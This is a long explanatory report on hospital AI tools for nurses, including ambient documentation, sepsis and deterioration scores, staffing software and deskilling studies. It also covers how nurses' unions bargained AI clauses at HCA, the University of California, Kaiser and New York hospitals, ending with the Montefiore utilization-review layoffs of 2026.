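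*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments in one health system, found that clinicians with the AI tool finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6 hours earlier for patients who went home. Patients also gave higher ratings for how well clinicians listened. The researchers pointed out that clinicians are newly responsible for reviewing, editing and legally signing machine-written drafts. This requires close attention, because other studies have found that such drafts sometimes invent or omit information.

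These results may not carry over to bedside nurses, who document differently. Much of a nurse's charting consists of short entries in the fixed fields of a flowsheet, such as a blood pressure, a pain score or the time she turned a patient. She makes these entries throughout the shift, often with no conversation for software to transcribe. Vendors are now selling products designed for this kind of charting. In September 2026 Oracle Health launched an AI agent for hospital nurses that enters spoken observations into individual chart fields, summarizes records and answers spoken searches, according to *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026).

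Older software often disappointed nurses. *Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process*, a review of programs that help hospital nurses plan care, describes increased charting time as a major concern because it left nurses less time at the bedside. Some nurses came to see the software as another burden. A voice tool may do better because it should require less typing. The network could test this by timing nurses' charting before and after it gives them Abridge, including the minutes they spend correcting drafts.

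Highmark and Abridge are also developing a feature that compares a doctor's conversation with the insurer's requirements for approving a treatment and prompts the doctor for anything missing. Medford said this would end the "back and forth" with the insurance company. Some hospital nurses, including those in utilization review, do that kind of work, and the feature could matter more to them than any bedside tool. The network has a strong financial reason to expand it because its parent company pays for the paperwork at both the hospitals and the insurer.

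### Deterioration scores

The best-known deterioration score in American hospitals is the sepsis model from Epic, the country's largest vendor of hospital records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it, many without testing it on their own patients. Outside tests of the model, beginning with an influential one in 2021, were mostly unfavorable.

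Researchers usually grade such models by the area under a curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The first Epic model got between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely problem was that the model counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already knew.

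Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists laboratory results, vital signs, medications and nurses' flowsheet assessments among the model's inputs. Each hospital can tune the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

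The largest test of the new version covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the new version outperformed the old one at every site. They then set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours | Median warning before sepsis |
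|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 4.2 hours |

At the typical site, the warnings came a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But at this threshold the model missed four cases in ten, and it took 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so many of those alerts concern the same patient. A hospital can silence repeats for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

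The results were weakest at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites where all the patients came from a large academic hospital. Wong and colleagues think this is because such hospitals have more complicated patients, who more often develop sepsis after admission. Allegheny General is also a teaching hospital that takes very sick patients, so its results would probably be closer to Michigan's than Cleveland's.

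Someone also has to sort the true alerts from the false ones, and the researchers suggest screening by the bedside nurse as one option. If a nurse took ten minutes per alert to examine the patient, repeat the vital signs and call a doctor, 35 alerts per case would require almost six hours of nursing for every case caught in the 12-hour window. The ten minutes is a guess, and silencing repeat alerts would lower the total considerably. Saving a life may well justify the time, but a staffing plan has to include it.

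### A score built on nurses' judgment

Researchers led by Columbia University developed a different kind of deterioration score, the CONCERN Early Warning System, which looks for signs in the chart that nurses are worried about a patient. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on him more often and at unusual times, and those extra checks show up in the chart before his vital signs change. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the 2021 plan for the system's trial, describes these patterns as signs of nurses' "increased surveillance." The system turns them into an hourly risk score for the whole care team.

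Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters over a year in 74 clinical units, about half of them with the system. Patients with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that the system detected decline nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, and that patients with the system were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The extra transfers are consistent with the lower death rate if doctors were acting sooner on patients who needed help.

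The 35.6% figure is a reduction in the risk of dying at any given moment, so it does not mean that 35.6% fewer patients died. A later correction lowered the trial's reported reduction in the length of hospital stays from 11.2% to about 4%, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration and found no clear evidence that predictive scores reduce deaths. Their estimate was compatible with effects ranging from a 39% reduction in the odds of death to more than a doubling, and they had very low confidence in it. The main analysis did not include CONCERN, which had mixed intensive care units with ordinary wards and was more than four times as large as the six trials in that analysis combined. CONCERN is therefore the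 best reason to think such a score can save lives, but one trial of one system is weak evidence about Epic's model or any other.

The review also explains how an accurate score can fail to help. The hospital may put it on a screen that no one checks, or never decide who should respond. Doctors and nurses may not trust it, or it may arrive after they have noticed the problem. Avoiding these failures depends on having enough staff with time to act.

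Another reason CONCERN needs well-staffed wards is that its score depends on nurses making extra checks. If a hospital used reassuring scores to justify giving each nurse more patients, nurses would have less time for those checks, and a patient could look safe because no one had been in to see him. The trial didn't test this, but it follows from how the system works. Automating nurses' charting could cause a similar problem by changing when entries are made.

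Reporting on the network does not make clear whether Allegheny General uses a deterioration score. PublicSource's account of the network's AI covers cameras, note-taking and call centers but not sepsis models or other risk scores. The hospital could probably add a deterioration score without buying a new system, because the network keeps its records in Epic.

### Software for staffing

Deterioration scores can also affect how many patients a nurse gets. At a Canadian hospital that introduced CHARTwatch, bedside nurses and charge nurses, who run a shift, used the system's risk information when assigning patients to nurses. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarizes the original study, by Verma and colleagues. A charge nurse could use such a score to give a lighter load to a colleague with a very sick patient, or to give an extra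 patient to a nurse whose patients all had low scores. The ratios at Allegheny General would limit the second use.

Other software, designed for staffing, forecasts how many patients each unit will have in the coming hours or days, typically from past admissions, the calendar and scheduled operations. Managers can then call in nurses early or cancel shifts. If the forecast is too high, the hospital may pay a nurse it didn't need, but if it is too low, the nurses on duty must care for the extra patients until someone else arrives, or the patients wait.

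Acuity programs instead score each patient's need for care and convert the scores into hours of nursing. Hospitals did this long before AI. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* combined such a scoring system with direct timing of nurses' work. On a chest disease ward, the workload depended mainly on how much care each patient needed, while on a urology ward it depended mainly on the number of patients, a difference that a single ratio for both wards would not reflect.

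The same study also illustrates what nurses dislike about workload formulas. It found that existing staffing matched the calculated need, but that nurses spent a substantial share of their time on indirect care and personal activities. The researchers recommended reorganizing the work so that nurses could spend more time with patients, but a manager looking for savings could take the same figures as evidence that nurses had time to spare. The figures also depend on how direct care is defined. This study counted only face-to-face time, while others used a broader definition and got higher figures. Hospital software that counted only face-to-face time as work would treat preparing medications or calling a patient's family as spare time.

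In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, 53% of hospitals used AI for scheduling, though scheduling may include patients' appointments as well as nurses' shifts. PublicSource did not report that Allegheny General or the network uses staffing software of either kind.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

A nurse who relies on an alert may become worse at noticing trouble without it. Doctors commonly fear this kind of skill loss, but there is much less direct evidence that it happens. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 88% of 1,692 physicians were at least mildly concerned about it, with stronger concern among those early in their careers.

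The main study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in August 2025, was about colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centers introduced it. The sample was 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterward.

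That is a large drop, and missed adenomas matter to patients. But the study was not randomized, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference small enough to be chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software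 and dropped to 36.3% after losing it, but after adjusting for differences among patients, the researchers found no lasting change in either direction.

Pedersen and colleagues measured something slightly different from the Polish team, and some of the less experienced doctors in their trial did very few procedures in the final phase. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. The two studies don't settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skill, even for colonoscopy.

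The colonoscopy findings apply only partly to nursing. Colonoscopy is a visual search that one doctor repeats hundreds of times, and researchers can count what the doctor finds. The closest nursing equivalent is probably watching for falls, where a nurse could get used to waiting for the camera. Recognizing that a patient is getting worse is a broader skill. It draws on his color, his breathing, what his family says and how he seemed an hour ago, so the nurse usually has more to go on than the score. That may keep her from depending on the score too much, but it also makes a gradual loss of skill harder to measure.

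New nurses may be at greater risk than experienced ones, because they might never develop the skill. Neither study tested that, since even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. This matters at Allegheny General, where the union said in 2023 that many experienced nurses had left. A hospital could check for the problem by asking nurses to record their own assessment before they see the score and tracking whether those assessments get worse over time.

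### What happens to the time saved

Allegheny Health Network's case for these tools begins with the staff shortage. Pennsylvania's labor department estimates that the state's hospitals will need nearly 9,000 more registered nurses every year through 2032. Bethany Casagranda, who heads the network's physician organization, argued in the Abridge announcement that less paperwork can reduce both burnout and shortages. If a tool keeps exhausted nurses from quitting, their colleagues benefit too.

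SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania accepts that AI could have benefits, but it told PublicSource that it fears "more tasks to be piled on top of fewer health care workers." The union said health systems had spent decades reducing the time workers can spend with patients to cut labor costs. Melissa DeiCas, a nurse-midwife at UPMC Magee-Womens Hospital, similarly worried about pressure for shorter visits. She said UPMC already pays providers extra for meeting targets for new patients, though no one had pressed her to use AI.

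Medford answered that the outcome depends on managers. "That time back doesn't necessarily mean more patients," he said, adding that leaders like him have to argue for using it to reduce burnout. He seems to see the same danger as the union. But his assurance depends on who is in charge and on the budget, and nurses can't file a grievance if it isn't kept, because it was only a remark to a reporter.

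In the study that found a saving of 13.4 minutes per eight patient-hours, clinicians also saw an average of 0.49 more patients a week. A clinician with 32 scheduled hours would save about 54 minutes a week, and the additional patients would take up about 15 of those minutes if each visit lasted 30 minutes. On this rough estimate, most of the saved time did not go to additional patients. That is reassuring, but the study covered clinicians with scheduled visits, and employers may ask for more once the software is routine.

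As long as Allegheny General keeps its nurse-to-patient ratios, it can't respond to faster charting by assigning nurses more patients than the limit allows. But the ratios don't limit tasks, so the hospital could fill the time saved with more work for each patient. It could replace sitters with cameras and have nurses answer the alarms, or employ fewer aides and clerks and give their work to nurses.

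## The first AI clauses in nurses' contracts, 2024 and 2025

Nurses elsewhere were already bargaining over AI. National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, made AI a public issue in the spring of 2024. On April 22 hundreds of nurses protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco, and five days later nearly 100 gathered in Nashville, where the hospital chain HCA Healthcare is based, according to *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. On May 15 the union published a survey of its members and called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care.

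Over the next 18 months the union won AI terms from HCA and the University of California. A separate group of unions negotiated a more elaborate agreement with Kaiser.

### The 2024 survey

More than 2,300 registered nurses answered the survey between January 18 and March 4, 2024. National Nurses United reported that 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when adopting AI.

The union also found that 48% of nurses whose employers use software to write handoffs said the automated reports did not match their own assessment of the patient. Only about 12% of all nurses surveyed said their handoffs were written that way. If the 48% is a share of that same group, about 130 people reported a mismatch, or 6% of the sample. At facilities with devices that capture images and sound, for example to assess a wound, 29% of nurses said they could not change what the software had produced.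 Where hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome or discharge, 40% said they couldn't modify the score. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* incorrectly presented the 48% and 29% as shares of everyone who responded.

Half of the nurses said their employer used acuity software, which measures how much care patients need. Of those nurses, 69%, about a third of the whole sample, said its measurements didn't match their own. Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of the national union, said the software's errors lead to more errors. When it underestimates patients' needs, the hospital assigns too few nurses, who then fall behind on the charting that the software relies on.

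The union's announcement gives no sampling method or response rate. A random sample of 2,300 nurses would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but members who are angry about AI are more likely to fill out a survey about it, and no one can calculate how much that changed the results. The union was also campaigning on the issue while it collected the answers. The survey measured whether nurses disagreed with the scores, but not which was right. Finding that out requires following the patients, as the studies of Epic's sepsis model did.

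The survey is better evidence about things nurses can observe directly, such as whether the software lets them correct a score. If even a few hospitals don't allow corrections, that is a specific problem a contract could fix. The union's negotiators also learned from the results which complaints members might be willing to strike over.

Surveys by others suggest that the distrust isn't only a union position. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* found in 2025 that nurses' most common concern was the accuracy of AI's output, which 33% cited. In a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 39% of nurses were unsure whether the AI at their workplace was safe for patients. Among nurses who used AI, 53% trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Using a good tool may have led some of them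 to trust AI, but nurses who already trusted it were also more likely to try it.

### Older language on technology

Nurses' unions had bargained over technology long before generative AI. When hospitals were moving to electronic records during the George W. Bush administration, the California Nurses Association proposed a "technology assessment group" of nurses to evaluate new systems, according to National Nurses United's magazine. It also wanted new technology to be optional for caregivers. The union later developed standard wording under which technology "shall not limit the RN's scope of practice," including the full exercise of clinical judgment.

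By 2025 the union was adding AI to this language at several hospitals. National Nurses United reported that nurses at USC Verdugo Hills Hospital in Glendale won protections against the expansion of AI in nursing. It also reported that more than 950 nurses at HCA's Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose won what it called strong new language against replacing nurses with technology.

### Mission Hospital

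Nurses at Mission Hospital, an HCA hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, have one of the earliest AI clauses, and possibly one of the strongest. They ratified their first union contract in 2021. Healthcare Brew, citing the union, reports that their second contract, from 2024, bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. The hospital didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment.

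Talks on the Mission contract began in April 2024, and the old contract expired in July. By Labor Day, 97% of the nurses who voted had authorized a strike, according to WUNC's *Mission Hospital nurses vote to authorize strike* (2024). Then Hurricane Helene flooded the region. The hospital ran on generators for several days, and nurses charted on paper. Soon afterward, HCA met in Orlando with nurses from 17 of its hospitals in six states, all working under expired contracts. Carolina Public Press reported that Hannah Drummond, a Mission nurse, left a long post-storm shift to fly there. An HCA spokesperson declined to say how the storm had affected the negotiations.

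Drummond, the hospital's chief nurse representative, later used the storm as an argument for the AI clause. She told Healthcare Brew that nurses who had come to rely on generative AI would have been in serious trouble when the power failed. That is a good reason to keep nurses in practice, though a hospital could also do this with regular drills. She said the hospital hadn't wanted to agree to the clause and that the nurses had "forced their hand."

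The union described the terms more modestly at the time. In October 2024, National Nurses United announced that the new HCA contracts would ensure that nurses "have a say in the implementation of new technology like artificial intelligence." Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* repeated that wording for all 17 hospitals. Having a say is much weaker than a right of approval, and a union that had just won a veto over AI from the country's largest hospital chain would probably have said so. Mission's nurses may have won more than the others, or the later account may have overstated what they won. The clause doesn't appear to be public, so the stronger reading depends on the union's description of it.

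If the contract requires nurses' approval, the union could file a grievance the day the hospital turns on a new tool without it, and ask an arbitrator to order the tool shut off. But if nurses only have a say, the hospital could hold a meeting, hear their objections and go ahead.

Even a veto would be hard to apply to software the hospital already has. An Epic update can add a prediction to a screen that nurses have used for years, and someone would have to decide whether the prediction was a new use of AI that needed approval. Drummond said it is possible to opt out of the AI in Epic, which would help if the hospital can switch off individual features. The union would still have to learn about a feature before it could object.

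### The University of California

The University of California's contract is public, so readers can compare the union's description with the text. About 25,000 nurses at 19 facilities ratified it on November 22, 2025, and it runs until January 2, 2030. The tentative deal, reached a few days earlier, averted a two-day strike, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*. In *Tentative Agreement Reached*, a summary for members, the California Nurses Association promised that nurses would "play a central role in selecting, designing, and validating new technology," including AI.

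Article 42 of the contract, which the University of California (2026) has posted in full, begins with the general rule that clinical technology, including AI, is "intended to complement, not diminish, nursing skills, judgment and decision-making." The technology may not limit a nurse's clinical judgment in assessing patients or planning and carrying out their care, and the university may not use it "to replace the Nurse's role in delivery of care."

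The article then gives nurses a part in choosing the technology. Each medical center may have a Professional Practice Committee of nurses from the bargaining unit. When the university considers new technology that affects nursing care, the committee's representatives "shall be entitled to participate in the selection, design, building and validation processes." This lets them participate unusually early, before the university buys anything. But they can only recommend measures to improve care. The University of California's *Professional Practice Committee*, an older version of the committee's rules, also describes the committee's purpose as making recommendations to nursing managers. The phrase "central role" therefore overstates the nurses' power, because the university can still buy a product they opposed.

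Most of this language also predates the 2025 negotiations. The 2022 to 2025 contract, as posted by the University of California (2025), has the same right to participate and the same protection for clinical judgment. The new version adds a paragraph recognizing the importance of nurses' involvement, and it names AI. Naming AI settles whether it counts as technology under the article, though an arbitrator would probably have ruled that it did anyway.

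According to the union's summary, the committees' meeting time rose from three hours to four, and they gained seats, with one for every 100 nurses in a unit. This change has drawn less notice but may do more for the nurses, because evaluating a sepsis model takes time and some training in statistics, and a committee that also handles staffing complaints will struggle to do it in an afternoon. Neither side seems to have published an example of nurses changing or stopping a purchase under the old contract, which would be the best evidence that the right to participate has any effect.

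Until 2030, the nurses' protection against a new AI tool consists mainly of Article 42 and the contract's other written terms. The university keeps the right "to introduce new or improved methods, programs, equipment, or facilities" and doesn't have to bargain over such decisions while the contract lasts. In a separate article, both sides give up the right to demand bargaining on any subject until the contract ends, even one that neither had thought of when they signed. The National Labor Relations Board's changing tests for such waivers don't apply, because the university is a public employer under California's labor law.

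Those terms are enforceable, at least on paper. The contract bars grievances over management's decisions unless the university violates "an express written provision," and Article 42 is one. If a medical center chose a new deterioration score without inviting the committee, the union would have a straightforward case, although the arbitrator might only order the university to consult the nurses about software already in use. A nurse disciplined for overriding the score could also rely on the article, since the discipline would limit her clinical judgment. A nurse who lost a utilization review job to software would have a harder time, because the university could argue that reading charts for an insurer isn't "delivery of care to patients."

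Article 42 doesn't mention staffing ratios. California nurses have less need for a contract to protect ratios because state law already sets them, while Pennsylvania nurses have to get both the ratios and protection for them from the same contract.

### How Kaiser and its unions negotiated

Kaiser Permanente, which covers 12.9 million people, combines an insurer with its own hospitals and clinics, as Highmark Health does. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. The California Nurses Association, whose members protested in San Francisco, does not belong to the Alliance.

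The main account of the talks is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, by Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the sessions. Thomas Kochan, an emeritus professor at MIT, had advised both sides beforehand. In the fall of 2024 he suggested that they set up a separate group on AI and offered a framework for involving workers at every stage, from defining the problem to helping those whose jobs change. Kaiser and the Alliance then agreed to let his team observe if the researchers stopped giving advice and showed both sides a draft before publication. Kochan did repeat his presentation to the group, at both sides' request.

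The researchers sat in on some of the union's private meetings but none of management's, so they know more about the union's reasoning. Kochan was also partly evaluating his own proposal, and the report strongly praises the process. But it plainly describes the agreement's weak points and includes its full text, so readers can check the report's conclusions.

Kaiser's AI group had 17 union representatives and 17 from management. They met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time, and spent more than 150 hours on the subject. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone makes a demand, because the two sides' needs may turn out to be compatible. They heard from outside experts, listed each side's interests, worked out options in small groups and sent joint recommendations to the main bargaining committee.

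The method uncovered some shared interests. Managers wanted to adopt AI quickly, and the union representatives answered that consulting workers early would save time, because Kaiser had previously bought tools that didn't suit the work. Few of the managers worked in clinical operations, and they often listened with great interest to union members' stories about such failures, which sometimes surprised them. Some useful information never came up in the negotiations, though. Some managers privately told the researchers that the existing joint committees accomplished little, and they resisted creating more without openly saying why.

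Kochan and colleagues believe that conventional bargaining couldn't have produced this agreement. They may be right about its joint structures, but nurses at the University of California won an earlier role in choosing technology through ordinary negotiations. A single hospital and its union could also hardly spare the time for the Kaiser method. If all 34 representatives attended throughout, the talks took more than 5,000 hours of their time.

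### The dispute over "inception"

The hardest question was when workers should become involved. The union side wanted them involved from "inception," when someone first identifies a problem and considers whether technology could solve it. A nurse consulted then might say that patients were falling because the ward had too few aides, and that cameras wouldn't help much. If she were consulted only after Kaiser had chosen a camera system, she could comment only on where to put the screens.

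Managers agreed that involving workers early could be useful but doubted it was practical. Discussions with vendors are often confidential, choosing software takes technical knowledge, and different parts of Kaiser make their own purchases. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of rollout planning. One warned that promising to involve workers at inception would lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots can start anywhere and no one could say exactly when inception was.

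The objection to the word "inception" is fair, but it could equally justify promising nothing about timing. A contract could avoid the problem by naming an event, such as Kaiser's first request for bids. The negotiators instead dropped the word, and the final text promises that employees' input will be part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include but is not limited to" identifying problems and designing solutions. Because of "may," a union would have trouble proving that Kaiser had consulted workers too late.

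Two other union requests also failed. Union members repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. That answer should worry patients as well as workers, since an organization can't easily monitor its AI tools without a list of them. The union side also proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees handle confidential and financial matters.

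### What the Kaiser agreement contains

The agreement creates a national task force with five members from the unions and five from management. It will hear about planned AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, advise on training and communication, and recommend ways to develop and introduce new tools. It can also discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. The task force can't block a project, but the unions keep the right to bargain locally over the effects of new technology.

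The agreement relies on more than 3,500 unit-based teams for ideas from the wards. In these teams, which date from 2005, workers and managers from the same department meet regularly to improve how it runs. Kaiser is to train the teams to spot problems that technology might solve. It is also to improve the database that tracks their projects, so that a team in Oregon can see what a team in California has tried. The negotiators never settled which body would pass ideas between the local teams and the task force.

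The passage on clinical judgment in the preamble, which sets out shared principles, grew out of an argument over the word "override." Union members wanted workers to have clear authority to reject an AI system's recommendations. Managers answered that the law already makes licensed professionals responsible for their decisions. That covers nurses, but the Alliance also represents many workers without licenses, and legal responsibility doesn't guarantee that the software lets users disagree. The compromise wording requires AI to "complement clinical judgment and professional practice," and people are to evaluate its output and be able to step in "as appropriate." "Professional practice" was meant to include the unlicensed workers. The agreement doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

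Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Its firmest commitment is that Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice," of any new AI that monitors productivity or performance. Workers can pursue disputes over this under their local contracts, but Kaiser doesn't need their consent to use the AI.

The AI group spent little time on layoffs because an older agreement already protects Alliance members' employment and income when Kaiser restructures or introduces technology. A union that copied the task force without that agreement would get much less protection, as the layoffs that tested one of New York's contracts in 2026 would show. For a local comparison, Kochan and colleagues cite a pilot project on state employees' use of AI that SEIU and the state of Pennsylvania agreed to evaluate together.

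### What Kaiser has done since

The main bargaining committee approved the AI agreement on August 22, 2025, but it couldn't take effect until the two sides settled on pay, which took seven more months. According to AFSCME's *Robust new contracts for Kaiser Health Care professionals boost patient safety*, 31,000 nurses and other professionals struck for five days in October, and many walked out again in January for nearly a month. In February 2026 Kaiser abandoned national bargaining and dealt with each local union separately. The locals reached agreements in March, with raises of 21.5% over four years, and each contract includes the AI agreement as an addendum.

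Two strikes took place despite the cooperative negotiations over AI, but the AI agreement survived them. It now depends on a damaged relationship between Kaiser and the Alliance. In the settlement, they promised to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" their 29-year partnership, which includes the unit-based teams.

Kaiser and the Alliance had 120 days after ratification to set up the task force, so the deadline was around the end of July 2026 or a little later. In their July report, Kochan and colleagues still described its launch as a future step and urged Kaiser to appoint to it the executives who choose and pay for technology. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the project database so that staff across Kaiser could see one another's AI pilots. There appears to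 be no public record yet of the task force meeting or of a worker's suggestion changing an AI tool.

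## New York's nurses' strike and the Montefiore layoffs, 2026

New York City nurses won AI clauses in their contracts in February 2026. Less than four months after nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx ratified theirs, the hospital told 12 of them that it was eliminating their jobs. Their union says AI software took over the work. The union filed a grievance, which was still open in December and is the first known test of whether a nurses' AI clause protects against layoffs.

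### The strike

The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an affiliate of National Nurses United, began bargaining with 12 private hospitals in September 2025, and the old contracts expired on December 31. Four days before its strike deadline, the union reached its first tentative agreements, with four safety-net hospitals. These are among the poorest of the hospitals and treat many patients who are poor or uninsured. NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract* lists "model AI language" among the terms, intended to ensure that patients always have a real nurse at the bedside. The union therefore had standard wording in mind before the strike, though the larger hospitals did not all agree to the same terms.

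On January 12, nearly 15,000 nurses walked out at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian, beginning the largest and longest nurses' strike in the city's history. *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards* (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026) reports that the hospitals called the union's demands unreasonable and exorbitant. The hospitals kept operating with temporary nurses. Their trade association said they spent about $100 million in total on these nurses, according to THE CITY's *Nurses’ union, Mount Sinai and Montefiore reach tentative agreement to end strike* (2026).

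After mediators presented a final proposal in early February, nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai accepted their deals. The vote at Montefiore was 86% in favor, according to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), and the last nurses at the two systems were due back at work by February 14. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected the proposal for their hospital, and some accused their own union of going behind their backs to force a settlement, according to Documented's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Reach Tentative Deal with NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*. The NewYork-Presbyterian nurses approved a second deal on February 21, the strike's 41st day, with 93% in favor. Only they stayed out that long, though news accounts often describe the Montefiore walkout as a 41-day strike too.

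The contracts raised pay by about 12% over three years, compared with 18% under the previous ones. They also kept the staffing rules that the union won in 2023 and enforces through arbitration. THE CITY reported that Mount Sinai has paid nurses millions of dollars under those rules.

### What the AI clauses require

NYSNA announced in *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) that more than 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals had contractual safeguards against AI for the first time. The terms differed at each of the three systems where nurses had struck.

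The closest thing to a published text of the Montefiore clause is in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026), a report for Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists. The clause applies "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, or if the technology interferes with or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. Montefiore must then meet with the union to "avoid those impacts." Gothamist, which obtained a copy of the tentative agreement, reported in *Striking NYC nurses reach tentative contract agreements at Mt Sinai and Montefiore* that a separate provision lets nurses use their clinical judgment to override patient care decisions supplied by AI or machine learning.

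The quoted wording requires a meeting with a purpose. It doesn't require the union's consent, set a deadline or promise that anyone will keep a job. The full clause doesn't appear to be public and may contain more. But if the quoted wording covers its main terms, the clause is much weaker than the staffing rules in the same contract, which set a number the hospital must meet and let an arbitrator award money when it doesn't.

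The Montefiore clause does have one advantage for the union, in that it depends on the technology's effect, not on when the hospital introduced it. A tool that Montefiore had used for years would come under the clause once it started to reduce staffing.

At Mount Sinai, by contrast, the hospital promised that AI would support nurses and that it would notify the union before rolling out new technology affecting their practice, according to a union fact sheet that Gothamist obtained. Advance notice gives nurses time to object while the hospital can still change its plans. But it doesn't help with tools already in use, such as Sofiya, an AI assistant in the cardiac catheterization lab. Maher quotes a nurse leader named Forbes, who complained that nurses have to check Sofiya's work for mistakes. Robbie Freeman, the hospital's chief digital transformation officer, said that it wants AI to support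 clinical decisions, not replace them. If Sofiya adds to nurses' work, the promise of support might give them an argument, though a vague one.

At NewYork-Presbyterian, the union announced safeguards but doesn't appear to have published their terms.

### How twelve nurses lost their jobs

The 12 Montefiore nurses worked in utilization review, on cases from all three of the hospital's Bronx campuses. They justified patients' care to insurers, supplied missing information, answered insurers' questions and appealed denials, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026). The hospital depends on this work to get paid, and patients depend on it to avoid bills for treatment their insurers refuse to cover.

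When the nurses returned from the strike in February, they had to start using a tool from Datavant, a health data company, that shortens the process of sending patients' information to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, told Prism (2026) that she and her colleagues thought the tool was meant to help with the backlog from the strike. But managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal.

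The nurses reported the change to their union representatives. On May 6, National Nurses Day, a representative told them that the hospital planned to eliminate all 12 positions. Human resources sent formal letters on May 28, giving 45 days' notice. Montefiore promised in the letters to look for other suitable positions under the contract but did not guarantee anyone a job.

On July 1 the union held an online town hall with the nurses and several elected officials. Shuler asked Montefiore to stop the layoffs, meet with the nurses and keep a licensed nurse on the final review of each case, according to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). She also said that AI should support nurses, so the union was not asking the hospital to give up the software. A compromise that kept some of the nurses to check its output seems to have been possible, but the jobs ended on July 12.

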